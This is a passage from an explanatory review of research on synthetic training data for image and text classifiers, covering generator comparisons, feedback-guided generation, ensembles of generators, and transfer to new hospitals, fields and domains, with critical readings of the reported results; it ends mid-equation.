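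In the main experiment, the learner was a small network on top of fixed features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. On arm injuries, AugMix scored 37.78%, plain duplication scored 39.37%, and six of the seven generators beat both. The ranking changed on other tasks. Images from gpt-image-1.5 gave the best result on severe bleeding, 82.50%, but 47.00% on torso wounds, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. Zhang and colleagues think its images of severe bleeding showed exaggerated textbook cases that made the class easy to detect.

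They repeated the comparison by training an entire ResNet-50. The table gives the difference from AugMix in percentage points.

| Method | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
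| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

Zhang and colleagues stress that no method wins on every task. On average, though, all three methods that start from a real photograph do better than AugMix, and all four that generate images from scratch do worse. Each validation set has only about 63 people, so single results such as the 32.6 points for head wounds could easily be luck. But the overall pattern agrees with the main experiment, where images closer to the real ones in DINOv2's features generally helped more.

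StyleGAN2 shows the first failure because it partly copied its training images. In the bleeding class, 3.1% of its images were closer to a training image than 99% of real photographs are to their nearest neighbours. Stable Diffusion shows the second failure because most of its images lie in a region of feature space that hardly overlaps with that of the real images. Changing the mixing ratio did not fix any of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. The best ratio was 1 for IP-Adapter, 2 for gpt-image-1.5 and 5 for Img2Img, and all three did worse at 10.

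To test whether the learner gained anything from the remaining images, Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 good ones by hand from each of the five other methods. They then tested classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix on these images. Recall was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real photographs, with the largest differences for DreamBooth and Img2Img. This suggests that the images did not cover new and difficult cases, which should have led to lower recall.

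This supports the idea that generators simplify, but it probably overstates the effect. People who pick clear, correctly labelled images tend to pick easy ones, a bias that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Img2Img's pictures are also variants of training photographs, so they may have been easy to classify because the classifiers had already learned the originals.

When Zhang and colleagues added hand-picked generated images directly to the real photographs, the classifier tended to predict only the most common class. They saw a modest benefit when they also applied AugMix to the combined set, which beat AugMix on real photographs alone in 11 of 25 combinations of method and task. Img2Img images improved results by 5.0% on average and IP-Adapter images by 3.7%, mostly on arm injuries, while DreamBooth and gpt-image-1.5 images made them worse.

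Zhang and colleagues then tested the methods on photographs of robotic welds, where the task was to separate good welds from defective ones. They enlarged a set of 500 real images per class to 2,000. AugMix scored 80.46%, and the five generative methods scored between 75.41% and 77.79%. Img2Img, starting from 500 real images per class, matched the 77.48% baseline trained on 2,000 real images per class. But without a score for the 500 real images alone, we can't tell whether the generated ones contributed anything. The experiment does show that AugMix made better use of the same 500 images, with almost no extra computation.

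### Generating what the learner finds hard

If easy images teach little, an obvious response is to generate difficult ones. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that steers the generator towards informative images from the start, whereas earlier methods generated a large set and discarded the uninformative ones. The paper reports better accuracy growth with far fewer images and training steps.

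Choosing images by difficulty alone is risky, however, because mislabelled and garbled images are also hard to classify. The other methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem. Li and colleagues' system, GenDataAgent, starts from the real training images for which the learner gives the correct class the lowest probability. A language model slightly rewrites their captions, and Stable Diffusion generates images from the new captions. The system removes outliers by discarding the images whose gradients vary least between successive stages of training. As the learner improves, the system chooses new images to imitate.

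*UtilGen* (2025) defines an image's usefulness by its effect on the learner's loss on real validation data. A small network gives each training image a weight, and training adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The weights then serve as scores for fine-tuning the generator and adjusting its prompts.

Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, use feedback to decide how strongly to alter each image. They track the learner's loss on each real image and how fast that loss is falling. Images that are hard for the learner get mild changes, and easy ones get stronger changes. The method rotates, resizes or partly covers the object, then uses Stable Diffusion to generate a new background around it.

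The table compares average accuracy in per cent with the strongest rival in each paper.

| Method | Real only | Strongest rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenDataAgent, six datasets | 85.2 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| *UtilGen*, eight datasets | 34.7 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Xiang and colleagues, six natural datasets | 30.9 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| Xiang and colleagues, three medical datasets | 68.2 | 83.3 | 85.8 |

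The huge gains over real data come from weak baselines. Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on only the real images in the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, and it scored 6.8%. The real-only ResNet-50 in *UtilGen* scored 28.8%. Li and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and got 93.6%, more than either of the other methods reached with generated images. The first row is the most realistic for anyone who can use a pretrained network. RandAugment scored 85.3% in that row, so conventional augmentation, unusually, accounts for almost none of the gain.

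Feedback from the learner explains only part of the improvement over rival methods. The rival in the first row scores only 0.6 points lower than GenDataAgent, though it selects images by similarity instead of by the learner's weaknesses. Both use the same fine-tuned generator and rewritten captions. Xiang and colleagues' method reached 89.7% on Pets with feedback and 88.9% without it. Reversing the rule, so that hard images got the strong changes, gave 88.6%. Handling the object and background separately mattered more than feedback, since altering the whole image at once gave 86.2%.

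*UtilGen* also includes a comparison with GAP, which writes prompts to maximise the learner's loss on the generated images. Together with the real data, GAP's images gave an average accuracy of 54.2%, compared with 62.0% for images chosen by their effect on validation loss. The methods differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if many of the hardest images are hard because something is wrong with them.

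Images generated with feedback from one network seem to help other networks too. Images that *UtilGen* produced with feedback from a ResNet-50 raised a WideResNet's accuracy on a subset of ImageNet to 36.4%, compared with 31.8% for DataDream's images. Xiang and colleagues also found that images generated for a ResNet-50 worked well for three other networks. The feedback may therefore help more by identifying cases that are hard for most networks, or by producing better images, than by correcting one network's weaknesses.

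## What changes when several sources are combined?

Most of the experiments so far used examples from one generator at a time. Combining several sources can help if their errors partly cancel or if each source supplies variety that the others lack, but neither is guaranteed.

### Errors that cancel

In the mean-estimation example, 100 real draws with variance 1 give an expected squared error of 0.01. We now add 100 generated draws, which get half the weight. If they come from several sources, only their average bias *b̄* matters, and the error is

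$$\tfrac14\,\bar b^{\,2}+0.005.$$

| Generated draws | Average bias | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0100 |
| 100 with bias +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0150 |
| 50 with bias +0.2, 50 with −0.2 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 50 with bias +0.2, 50 more with +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0150 |
| 50 with bias +0.2, 50 with +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.0450 |
| 75 with bias +0.2, 25 with −0.6 | 0 | 0.0050 |

A single source with a bias of 0.2 raises the error from 0.010 to 0.015. If half the draws come from a source with the opposite bias, the error falls to 0.005, as if all the generated draws were real. A second source with the same bias does not reduce the error. A source with a bias of +0.6 differs more from the first but triples the error. The equally inaccurate source in the last row helps because it errs in the other direction and supplies only a quarter of the draws.

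The total number of generated draws is the same throughout the table. If two sources with opposite biases supplied 100 draws each, the error would fall further, to 0.0033. If they had the same bias, it would rise to 0.021.

We seldom know the biases in advance. Suppose the biases of *K* sources scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The expected value of *b̄*² is then

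$$0.04\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If the sources' biases are independent, the expected error falls from 0.015 with one source to 0.010 with two and 0.006 with ten. If the biases have a correlation of ½, even an unlimited number of sources only reduces the expected error to 0.010, the same as with the real draws alone. Generators that learned from the same web images probably share many of their errors, so adding another generator may cancel very little of the error.

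### Variety that one source lacks

Sources can also complement each other when neither has any bias. In the regression example with two directions, 100 real points gave an error of 0.0200, and adding 100 generated points that varied only in the first direction lowered it to 0.0133. Suppose half of the generated points come instead from a second source, which varies only in the second direction and also has variance 2. The sum of squared inputs in each direction is then 100 + 50 × 2 = 200, so the error is 1/200 + 1/200 = 0.0100. Adding 100 generated points that match the target's spread would give the same error, even though each source here varies in only one of the two directions.

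Whether two sources are complementary therefore depends on how they relate to the target, and a large difference between them is not enough. A second source complements the first if it errs in the opposite direction, or if it varies in ways that the target does and the first source doesn't.

### Several weak GANs against a stronger one

GANs often leave out parts of their training data, and two GANs trained on the same data may leave out different parts. In *Ensembles of GANs for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Eilertsen, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2021) trained several GANs independently on the same data and took an equal share of samples from each, keeping the total number of samples fixed. The GANs differed only because of chance in training.

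In the simplest test, the data formed 25 clusters of points. One GAN covered 18.8 clusters on average, two GANs together covered 24.6, and five covered all 25. The share of points that fell close to a cluster stayed at about 75%, so the ensemble improved coverage without improving the individual points. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) explains that a mixture can be more diverse than any of its generators, although the average quality of its samples can't exceed that of its best generator.

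Eilertsen and colleagues then trained classifiers on generated images alone. They divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and compared DCGAN, a simple early design, with PG-GAN, a more advanced one. A ResNet-18 trained on images from several DCGANs could outperform one trained on images from a single PG-GAN. A PG-GAN took 6.5 to 8 hours to train per class and a DCGAN a little over an hour, so using several DCGANs didn't necessarily take more training time. The classifier overfitted badly when its images came from a single GAN, and its accuracy on real test images swung widely during training. Adding more GANs made training steadier.

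The study reports each classifier's best score on the test images during training, which inflates all the scores. This also probably understates the benefit of ensembles, because it hides how classifiers trained on images from only a few GANs get worse later in training. Even with the largest ensembles, classifiers usually scored lower than those trained on real data.

The researchers also tried AdaGAN, which focuses each new GAN on images that the earlier ones covered poorly. It did not do significantly better than independent training, although its generators should complement each other more. In one experiment with DCGANs, AdaGAN was reproducing training images after seven rounds.

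Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, worked out which errors this kind of averaging can remove. In their setting, *K* generators train independently on the same real data, a separate learner trains on each generator's output, and we average the learners' predictions. For squared error,

$$\text{expected error}=\frac{V_{\text{learner}}+V_{\text{generator}}}{K}+V_{\text{real}}+(b_{\text{generator}}+b_{\text{learner}})^2+\text{noise}.$$

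*V*<sub>learner</sub> comes from the particular samples drawn and from chance in training the learner. *V*<sub>generator</sub> comes from chance in training the generator, such as which clusters it happened to miss. Averaging reduces both, but it does not reduce *V*<sub>real</sub>, which comes from chance in drawing the shared real sample, or the biases *b*, which include any flaw common to all the generators.

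Two datasets therefore give half of the possible improvement and ten give 90%. If one dataset gives an error of 0.20 and averaging over two gives 0.18, adding more datasets cannot bring it below 0.16. Generating one very large dataset from a single generator is less effective, because it reduces only the learner's term. In Räisä and Honkela's experiments, averaging helped most with learners that react strongly to individual examples, such as unpruned decision trees.

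Similarly, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that a language model fine-tuned on answers from several language models predicted human text better than one fine-tuned on a single model's answers to the same questions.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Sources based on different patients can contribute more than several generators trained on the same patients. Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, trained a diffusion model on 72,053 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Californian collection. For each X-ray, the model generated ten new images with the same diagnoses, age, sex and race. The researchers added these images to real X-rays from MIMIC, a Massachusetts collection, and trained a ConvNeXt to recognise 14 findings such as pneumonia and fractures. They tested the ConvNeXt on other patients from both collections and on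 270,384 X-rays from Emory University in Georgia.

They also trained the same classifier on real CheXpert X-rays with and without the generated ones. The table gives the average AUC. The MIMIC column covers the whole collection in the first two rows and only held-out patients in the last two.

| Training data | CheXpert | MIMIC | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real CheXpert | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.739 |
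| Real CheXpert, generated CheXpert | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.756 |
| Real MIMIC | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Real MIMIC, generated CheXpert | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.791 |

The generated images raised the MIMIC classifier's score on CheXpert by 0.043, and one generated image per CheXpert original was enough for 0.035 of that gain. This shows that the generated images contained useful information about CheXpert's Californian X-rays. But CheXpert was one of the two sources, so only Emory tests the combination on a hospital system outside both, and the gain there was 0.007.

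The extra volume alone could explain a gain of that size. Adding generated CheXpert images to the real ones raised the Emory score by 0.017 without bringing in a second source. Training on real MIMIC images gave a higher starting score, which left less room for improvement, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. The study doesn't include a run with real and generated MIMIC images, which would have helped to separate the effect of volume from that of the second source. The larger training sets may also have meant more training steps, since the researchers limited the number of epochs.

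The choice of real data made a bigger difference at Emory than the generated images did. Training on real MIMIC images alone gave a score of 0.784 there, compared with 0.756 for real CheXpert images and all their generated copies. MIMIC has more than twice as many training images, and the findings that tend to occur together in its patients are more like those at Emory.

Khosravi and colleagues found a sign of leakage too. The MIMIC classifier gained 0.070 instead of 0.043 on CheXpert images they had set aside for tuning, which the generator had trained on but the classifier had not. They conclude that a fair test set must come from a different distribution than the generator's source. All the gains are statistically significant by a test that resamples the test images but doesn't account for differences between training runs.

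### A large base source and a small second one

*Simple Domain Generalization for Strong Pixel-Level Image Tampering Detection in Modern VLMs* (2026) compares sources of training data for a detector that finds the parts of a photograph altered by an AI image editor. Each editor leaves its own traces, and the detector has to work on pictures from editors it was not trained on.

The researchers first trained a separate detector on pictures from each of six editors. The one trained on Qwen-Image pictures flagged 60.7% of the pictures altered by the other five editors. The detector trained on Gemini-2.5 pictures was next best at 28.3%, and the one trained on GPT-Image-2.0 pictures flagged only 11.9%. The researchers therefore chose Qwen-Image as the base and tried adding pictures from each of the others. Adding Gemini-2.5 pictures worked best, and these were also the pictures the Qwen-trained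 detector had missed most often.

The table shows the percentage of altered pictures that each detector flagged, with brackets where the editor was in the training set.

| Training sources | Gemini-2.5 | Gemini-3.1 | GPT-Image-2.0 | Seedream 4.5 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 41.2 | 52.4 | 69.8 | 83.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen-Image, Gemini-2.5 | (53.0) | 56.6 | 71.5 | 83.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-Image, GPT-Image-2.0, FLUX.2 | 34.4 | 27.4 | (82.8) | 71.7 | (82.1) |
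| Qwen-Image, Gemini-2.5, GPT-Image-2.0 | (83.1) | 80.0 | (87.4) | 80.7 | 62.7 |

Adding the second source helped less than it appears from the paper's averages, which cover different editors for different combinations of sources. On the four editors outside both training sets, the average score was 65.6% with Qwen-Image alone and 66.3% with the second source added. Most of the improvement was on Gemini-3.1, which is closely related to the added source, and the score on FLUX.2 fell.

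The combinations of three sources show more clearly that results depend on which sources are combined, rather than how many. With GPT-Image-2.0 and FLUX.2 added to the base, the detector was worse at spotting pictures from both Gemini models than with the base alone. With Gemini-2.5 and GPT-Image-2.0 added instead, it flagged 80.0% of the Gemini-3.1 pictures. The set-ups may differ somewhat between rows, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. These percentages leave out false alarms, so a detector that flags more pictures of every kind would look better. The researchers also chose their sources using results on the editors they later counted as unseen, which makes the final results somewhat optimistic.

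The final version used 70,000 Qwen-Image pictures and only 3,000 from Gemini-2.5, which the detector saw late in training. The detector flagged 79.6% of the pictures from the four unseen editors. With the same 3,000 Gemini-2.5 pictures, it flagged 65.0% when the training data included 30,000 Qwen-Image pictures, 64.9% with 150,000, and 63.4% with 380,000. Every run had the same number of training steps.

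The researchers suggest that a larger base dilutes the second source, whose share drops from about 4% to under 1%. Dilution fits the decline above 70,000 but can't explain the low score at 30,000, where the second source had its largest share, so too little base data may be a separate problem. Either way, adding pictures from the base source did not make up for missing variety.

### Pooling real collections

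The effect of coverage is easier to see when every source uses the same label rule, as in *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses no generated data. The paper examines networks that compare graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The label for each pair of graphs is their graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes, such as adding an edge or relabelling a node, that turns one into the other. This definition is the same for molecules, proteins and social networks, so correct labels from different collections never conflict.

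One study computed exact distances for 1.9 million pairs of graphs from 11 collections and tested 20 learning methods. Eighteen of the methods had lower error than the best conventional approximations when trained and tested on the same collection, but none did when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on.

The researchers then trained each method on seven collections together. For collections in this pool, combined training rarely beat training on the test collection alone. On five collections outside the pool, it beat single-source training in the large majority of cases. The other sources seem to help mainly when the training set doesn't already cover the target. The pool also contained more graphs than any single source, which may account for part of the gain, but if volume were the main cause, we would expect more improvement on the familiar collections too.

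The benefit of pooling also shrank as more labelled pairs from the new collection became available. With 100 pairs, starting from the pooled model cut the median error by 42.9% compared with training on those pairs alone. The reduction was 14.4% with 500 pairs and 6.2% with 2,000. Liu and colleagues used one fixed pool and trained each pooled model once, so other combinations might give different figures.

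Measuring similarity would not have made it easy to choose the best pool. The researchers compared the collections in several ways. Ranking pairs of collections by small local patterns and by overall connectivity gave two rankings with a correlation of only 0.40, so a source that looks close to the target by one measure may look distant by the other.

### Why paintings can beat street photographs

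If coverage matters, a varied source may be more useful than one that resembles the target. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) tested this with street scenes from a video game in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*. The learner had to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, first in the game and then in three collections of real street photographs. Style transfer repaints a scene with the colours and textures of another picture but keeps its layout, so the original labels still apply.

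One study compared two ways of adding variety with style transfer. The first repainted each scene once, in a style chosen from 10,000 paintings, and the second repainted it three times, in styles chosen from only 15. The first gave better results, even though the second produced three times as many images. With 15 styles and one repainting per scene, style transfer did little better than random changes in colour and brightness, which take almost no computation.

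The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, and 100 is a perfect match. A ResNet-18 scored 23.1 without any of the additions and 32.5 with the 10,000 styles. Sorting the paintings by texture complexity made no difference, with scores between 32.1 and 32.2 for the simple, medium and complex sets.

Styles taken from paintings worked better than styles taken from the real street photographs used for testing, even though the photographs should have brought the game scenes closer to the target. The paintings also beat styles taken from the game itself. Eisenhardt and colleagues argue that unrealistic textures force the network to rely on shape and layout, which carry over to real streets. Street photographs probably also vary less than paintings, so the experiment can't show how well an equally varied set of realistic styles would have worked.

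### When more diversity hurts

More variety is not always better. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, measured it with the Vendi score, which gives roughly the number of distinct examples in a dataset. If λ<sub>*i*</sub> are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between examples, scaled to add up to 1, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

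Four identical examples score 1, two pairs of identical examples score 2, and four completely different examples score 4. Random noise would therefore score very high. To correct for this, Ba and colleagues multiply the score by the cosine similarity between the features of the augmented dataset and those of the original, so a dataset must be both varied and similar to the real data to score well.

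The researchers tested the weighted score with a classifier that recognises complaints in tweets, using 18 training sets that mixed real tweets with ones written by GPT-4o. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.72. Accuracy fell when generated tweets replaced more than half of the real ones. If the researchers first discarded generated tweets that a classifier trained on real data got wrong, they could replace up to 70% without lowering accuracy. When they kept all the real tweets, they could add an equal number of generated ones without lowering accuracy.

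The correlation between the score and accuracy is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because the share of real data could affect both. Replacing more real tweets makes the dataset less like the original and removes real information. The difference between replacing real tweets and adding to them also supports this explanation.

Ba and colleagues also altered real tweets by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. These edits made the data more diverse, but too much diversity lowered accuracy, and random deletion tended to remove important information. They conclude that a lot of extra diversity can do harm when it adds no new information. Zhang and colleagues found with the injury photographs that more data alone doesn't reliably help either.

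The results for paintings and tweets are compatible because the two kinds of variation differ in whether they keep the labels correct. A road repainted as a watercolour is still a road, so the network learns to rely less on texture. A complaint without the word "broken" may no longer read as a complaint, but it is still labelled as one.

The weighted score can't fully separate these cases, because it penalises any departure from the original data. A network that is sensitive to texture might give repainted street scenes a low similarity score, even though training on them helped on real streets. It is therefore worth checking by hand that a sample of examples from a varied source are still labelled correctly before adding it.

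## Does it help on data from a new place or population?

A classifier trained on one hospital's scans will often do worse at a second hospital, which may have different scanners, older patients or more cases of some disease. Generated scans can help there only if they represent conditions that the training set lacks. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* treats this as a separate aim, called domain transfer, in which the samples should follow the target's distribution instead of the training set's. This assumes that the same rule relates scans to labels in both places.

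Estimating a mean shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose a measurement has variance 1 at both hospitals, but its mean is 0.5 at the home hospital and 0 at the new one. We add 100 generated draws to 100 real ones from the home hospital. The table gives the expected squared distance between the average of all the draws and each hospital's true mean.

| Generated draws added | Error at home | Error at the new hospital |
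|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.2600 |
| From a generator fitted to the same 100 draws | 0.0125 | 0.2625 |
| From a generator that matches the home hospital exactly | 0.0050 | 0.2550 |
| From a generator with a mean of 0.1 | 0.0450 | 0.0950 |

Perfect extra data from the home hospital halves the error at home but hardly changes it at the new hospital, where nearly all the error comes from the difference between the two hospitals. The generator with a mean of 0.1 cuts the error at the new hospital by almost two thirds but more than quadruples it at home. Someone who could test only at home would therefore reject the only generator that helps much at the new hospital.

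### Lymph nodes, chest X-rays and skin

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image, then tested classifiers trained with the generated images on patients from other places. They also measured fairness as the difference in performance between the groups on which a classifier did best and worst. For two of the three kinds, they could specify a group as well as a diagnosis when generating images. They generated images of every group equally often and kept each diagnosis as common as in the real data.

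Only the generator of skin photographs had trained on images from the target sites. It learned from labelled photographs of patients in Hawaii and California and from unlabelled photographs taken in Australia and Colombia. Ktena and colleagues measured what share of three kinds of skin cancer the classifier caught. In their hardest test, they cut the rarer sex in the labelled training set to at most 100 images. The generated images then raised that share by 27.3% on American patients and by 63.5% on the Australian images, relative to the baseline, and made the gap between the sexes in the Australian test 7.5 times smaller. The group that was rare in training was unusually common in the Australian test, so correcting the shortage had a larger effect there. With several conventional augmentations combined, the classifier also caught more cancers, but it became less fair.

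The lymph-node images came from five hospitals that stain tissue differently. Ktena and colleagues trained on three, used the fourth to choose between models, and tested on the fifth. The generator also had 1.8 million unlabelled images from the three training hospitals. Accuracy at the fifth hospital was 48.5% higher with both generated images and random colour changes than with neither, but only 3.2% higher than with colour changes alone. Colour changes alone therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain, which makes sense if the hospitals differ mainly in stain colour.

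For chest X-rays, the generator was trained on CheXpert, the Californian collection, and had no images from the target, a separate American collection called ChestX-ray14. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% on ChestX-ray14, more than on CheXpert, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. Unusually, training the classifier on generated images alone gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

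Kulynych and colleagues cite this study to support their argument that the source must hold information about the target, and they credit the gain to the unlabelled images from the deployment setting. That explanation fits the skin photographs but not the X-rays. The X-ray generator did learn from some images with uncertain diagnoses that the classifier left out, but those also came from CheXpert. Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images make a classifier rely less on coincidences in its training set. For example, about half the CheXpert cases of three other conditions also had fluid around the lungs, an overlap that is much rarer in ChestX-ray14. But the generated X-rays copied CheXpert's combinations of diagnoses, so they can't have helped by making that overlap less common. The gain is fairly reliable, since every method was trained for the same number of steps and with five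 random seeds, but its cause is unclear.

Improvements in fairness may not transfer to data from a new place or population either. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts from medical classifiers narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but that this fairness did not transfer to data from elsewhere. In Ktena and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% on CheXpert, but they could not check whether that improvement transferred to ChestX-ray14 because it doesn't record race.

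### Bone scans and a very weak baseline

Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*. Bone scintigraphy is a scan that shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The researchers trained a GAN on scans of 9,170 patients at Vienna General Hospital, then used the generated scans to help train a classifier whose only real data were 181 scans from a hospital in Brescia. They tested the classifier on 7,472 scans from hospitals in Italy, Portugal and China and from later patients in Vienna.

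One task was to detect signs of bone metastases, which appeared in only 11 of the 181 Brescia scans. A classifier trained on the Brescia scans performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.44 at Brescia and between 0.49 and 0.63 on the other four cohorts. Adding one generated scan per real scan raised the average AUC by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Adding 50 per real scan raised it by 0.33, from about 0.54 to about 0.87.

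The other task was to spot signs of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart. Brescia had 68 positive scans, and the baseline AUC was already between 0.90 and 0.98. Generated scans added 5 points on average, almost the most they could have added. The 33-point gain therefore applies to a hospital with almost no positive cases, and we shouldn't expect anything like it with an adequate training set. In the mixed chest X-ray experiment, where the real training set was large, the gain at a third hospital system was 0.007.

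Training on generated scans alone worked about as well as mixing them with the Brescia scans, so the Brescia scans contributed little. In effect, the generator carried knowledge from one large hospital over to others, across different scanners and tracers. The improvement in detecting metastases levelled off at about 9,000 generated scans, roughly the number of real scans used to train the generator.

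Haberl and colleagues compare classifiers trained on Brescia's real scans, on generated scans and on mixtures of the two. They also trained a classifier directly on the real Vienna scans, to discard generated scans whose label looked wrong, but left it out of the comparison. We therefore can't tell how much was lost by passing the information through a generator. They also warn that the later Vienna patients are not a fully independent test, because they come from the same hospital as the generator's training data.

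### Cowpeas in another field and another season

Plant breeders face the same problem when they want to count flowers and pods automatically in photographs from many fields. For *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026) photographed cowpeas at Davis and Kearney, California, in 2022 and 2023. A detector tested under the conditions it had trained on had an average precision of 76.3% for flowers and 65.1% for pods. These scores fell by less than two points on new varieties, but moving from Davis to Kearney lowered them to 51.7% and 51.3%.

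Kamangir and colleagues rendered 1,000 extra training images for each task with Helios, a rule-based program rather than a learned generator. Helios builds 3D plants and simulates how light falls on them. It places every flower and pod itself, so it can label them exactly. The outside knowledge came from people who had described how cowpeas grow and reflect light.

Rendered images lack the effects of a real camera, such as sensor noise, imperfect exposure and compression. Kamangir and colleagues added these effects and searched for settings that minimised the Wasserstein distance between rendered and real images. They measured this distance on image statistics such as brightness, contrast and noise, and on features from a pretrained network. The search required real photographs but no labels. They tried the method with 8-bit images, which have only 256 levels per colour, and with high-dynamic-range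 (HDR) images, which keep the simulated light values before rounding.

Detectors trained only on rendered images did poorly. Flower detection at Kearney scored 2.6% with unmodified 8-bit images and 22.8% with fitted HDR images. Adding a few labelled photographs from the target improved the results. The table compares a detector trained on real photographs from the other site or season with one trained on rendered images plus ten real photographs from the target, using the best reported settings.

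| Task and target | Real photographs from elsewhere | Rendered images and ten target photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, new site | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Pods, new site | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Flowers, new season | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Pods, new season | 50.2 | 35.2 |

The rendered images clearly helped, since ten Kearney photographs without them scored only 42.9% for flowers. With a single photograph, they raised pod detection at Kearney from 8.9% to 35.4% but made no real difference to the average flower score. The table's comparison isn't quite fair to the real data, though, because the detector in the first column had no photographs from the target. A breeder who already had the Davis photographs and labelled ten from Kearney would train on both, and Kamangir and colleagues don't report that combination.

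They conclude that the benefit depends on how closely the rendered images match real ones, but their evidence is mixed. For HDR images, replacing hand-picked settings with fitted ones reduced the measured distance between rendered and real images by 24% and raised the average score without target photographs from 12.2% to 15.3%. For 8-bit images, it reduced the distance by 26%, but the score barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.2%. The HDR images also did better overall, although their measured distance was larger. When the training set included target photographs, fitted settings significantly beat hand-picked ones for flowers but never for pods. A closer match seems to help only when the distance measure captures something the detector can use.

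### Steering a generator with a few target examples

One way to prepare a model for an unknown place is to vary its training images at random. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review such methods and caution that a new domain may still fall outside what the varied images cover. If we have even a few examples from the target domain, we can tailor the generated data to it instead.

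Wang, Chung and colleagues, in *Domain Gap Embeddings for Generative Dataset Augmentation*, do this without training the generator further. They convert the training images and a few unlabelled target images to CLIP features and subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta z=\bar z_{\text{target}}-\bar z_{\text{training}}.$$

The result is a direction that might stand for "more like a painting" or "with glasses". They add it to the features *z<sub>x</sub>* of each training image, and a diffusion model *g* that accepts CLIP features as input draws the new image:

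$$\hat x=g(z_x+C\,\Delta z+\varepsilon).$$

*C* sets the strength of the change, and ε adds a little random noise for variety. The new image keeps the original's label. Outlines taken from the original can also guide the generator so the object keeps its shape.

They tested the method on two shifts, from photographs to art and from satellite images taken in 2002–2012 to those taken in 2016–2017. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

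| Target | No generated images | RandAugment | Best rival generator | Domain gap embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 34.64 | 37.20 | 39.57 | 44.00 |
| Sketches | 24.70 | 26.26 | 29.46 | 34.96 |
| Newer satellite images, Asia | 66.27 | 64.35 | 71.63 | 72.62 |
| Newer satellite images, Americas | 64.65 | 70.47 | 78.35 | 78.94 |

The classifiers trained with generated images had 20 extra epochs, so comparing the method with the other generators is fairer than comparing it with the first column. The method scores about five points higher than the other generators on art and one point or less higher on satellite images. It used 345 target images for each kind of art and 64 for each satellite region.

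The method needs CLIP features that differ between the two places and a generator that can produce images like those from the target. Wang, Chung and colleagues expect difficulties with medical X-rays, which would rule out many of the cases where people most want help. Subtracting averages is also risky in medicine. If the target sample includes more sick patients than the training sample, the difference between the averages will partly reflect disease. Adding that difference to a healthy patient's scan could then make the scan look diseased while its label stays "healthy".

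Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SGN*, use labelled target examples to avoid mismatches of this kind. Like a VAE, their network encodes each example and decodes it again. It trains once, on labelled data from the source. Besides reconstructing its inputs, it learns codes *u* whose inner products depend only on the labels:

$$\langle u_i,u_j\rangle=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the labels match}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

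To make a new example for the target, the method encodes real target examples with the same label, mixes their codes and decodes the result. The mixing keeps the label. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ all belong to one class, then

$$\langle w u_1+(1-w)u_2,\;u_3\rangle=w+(1-w)=1,$$

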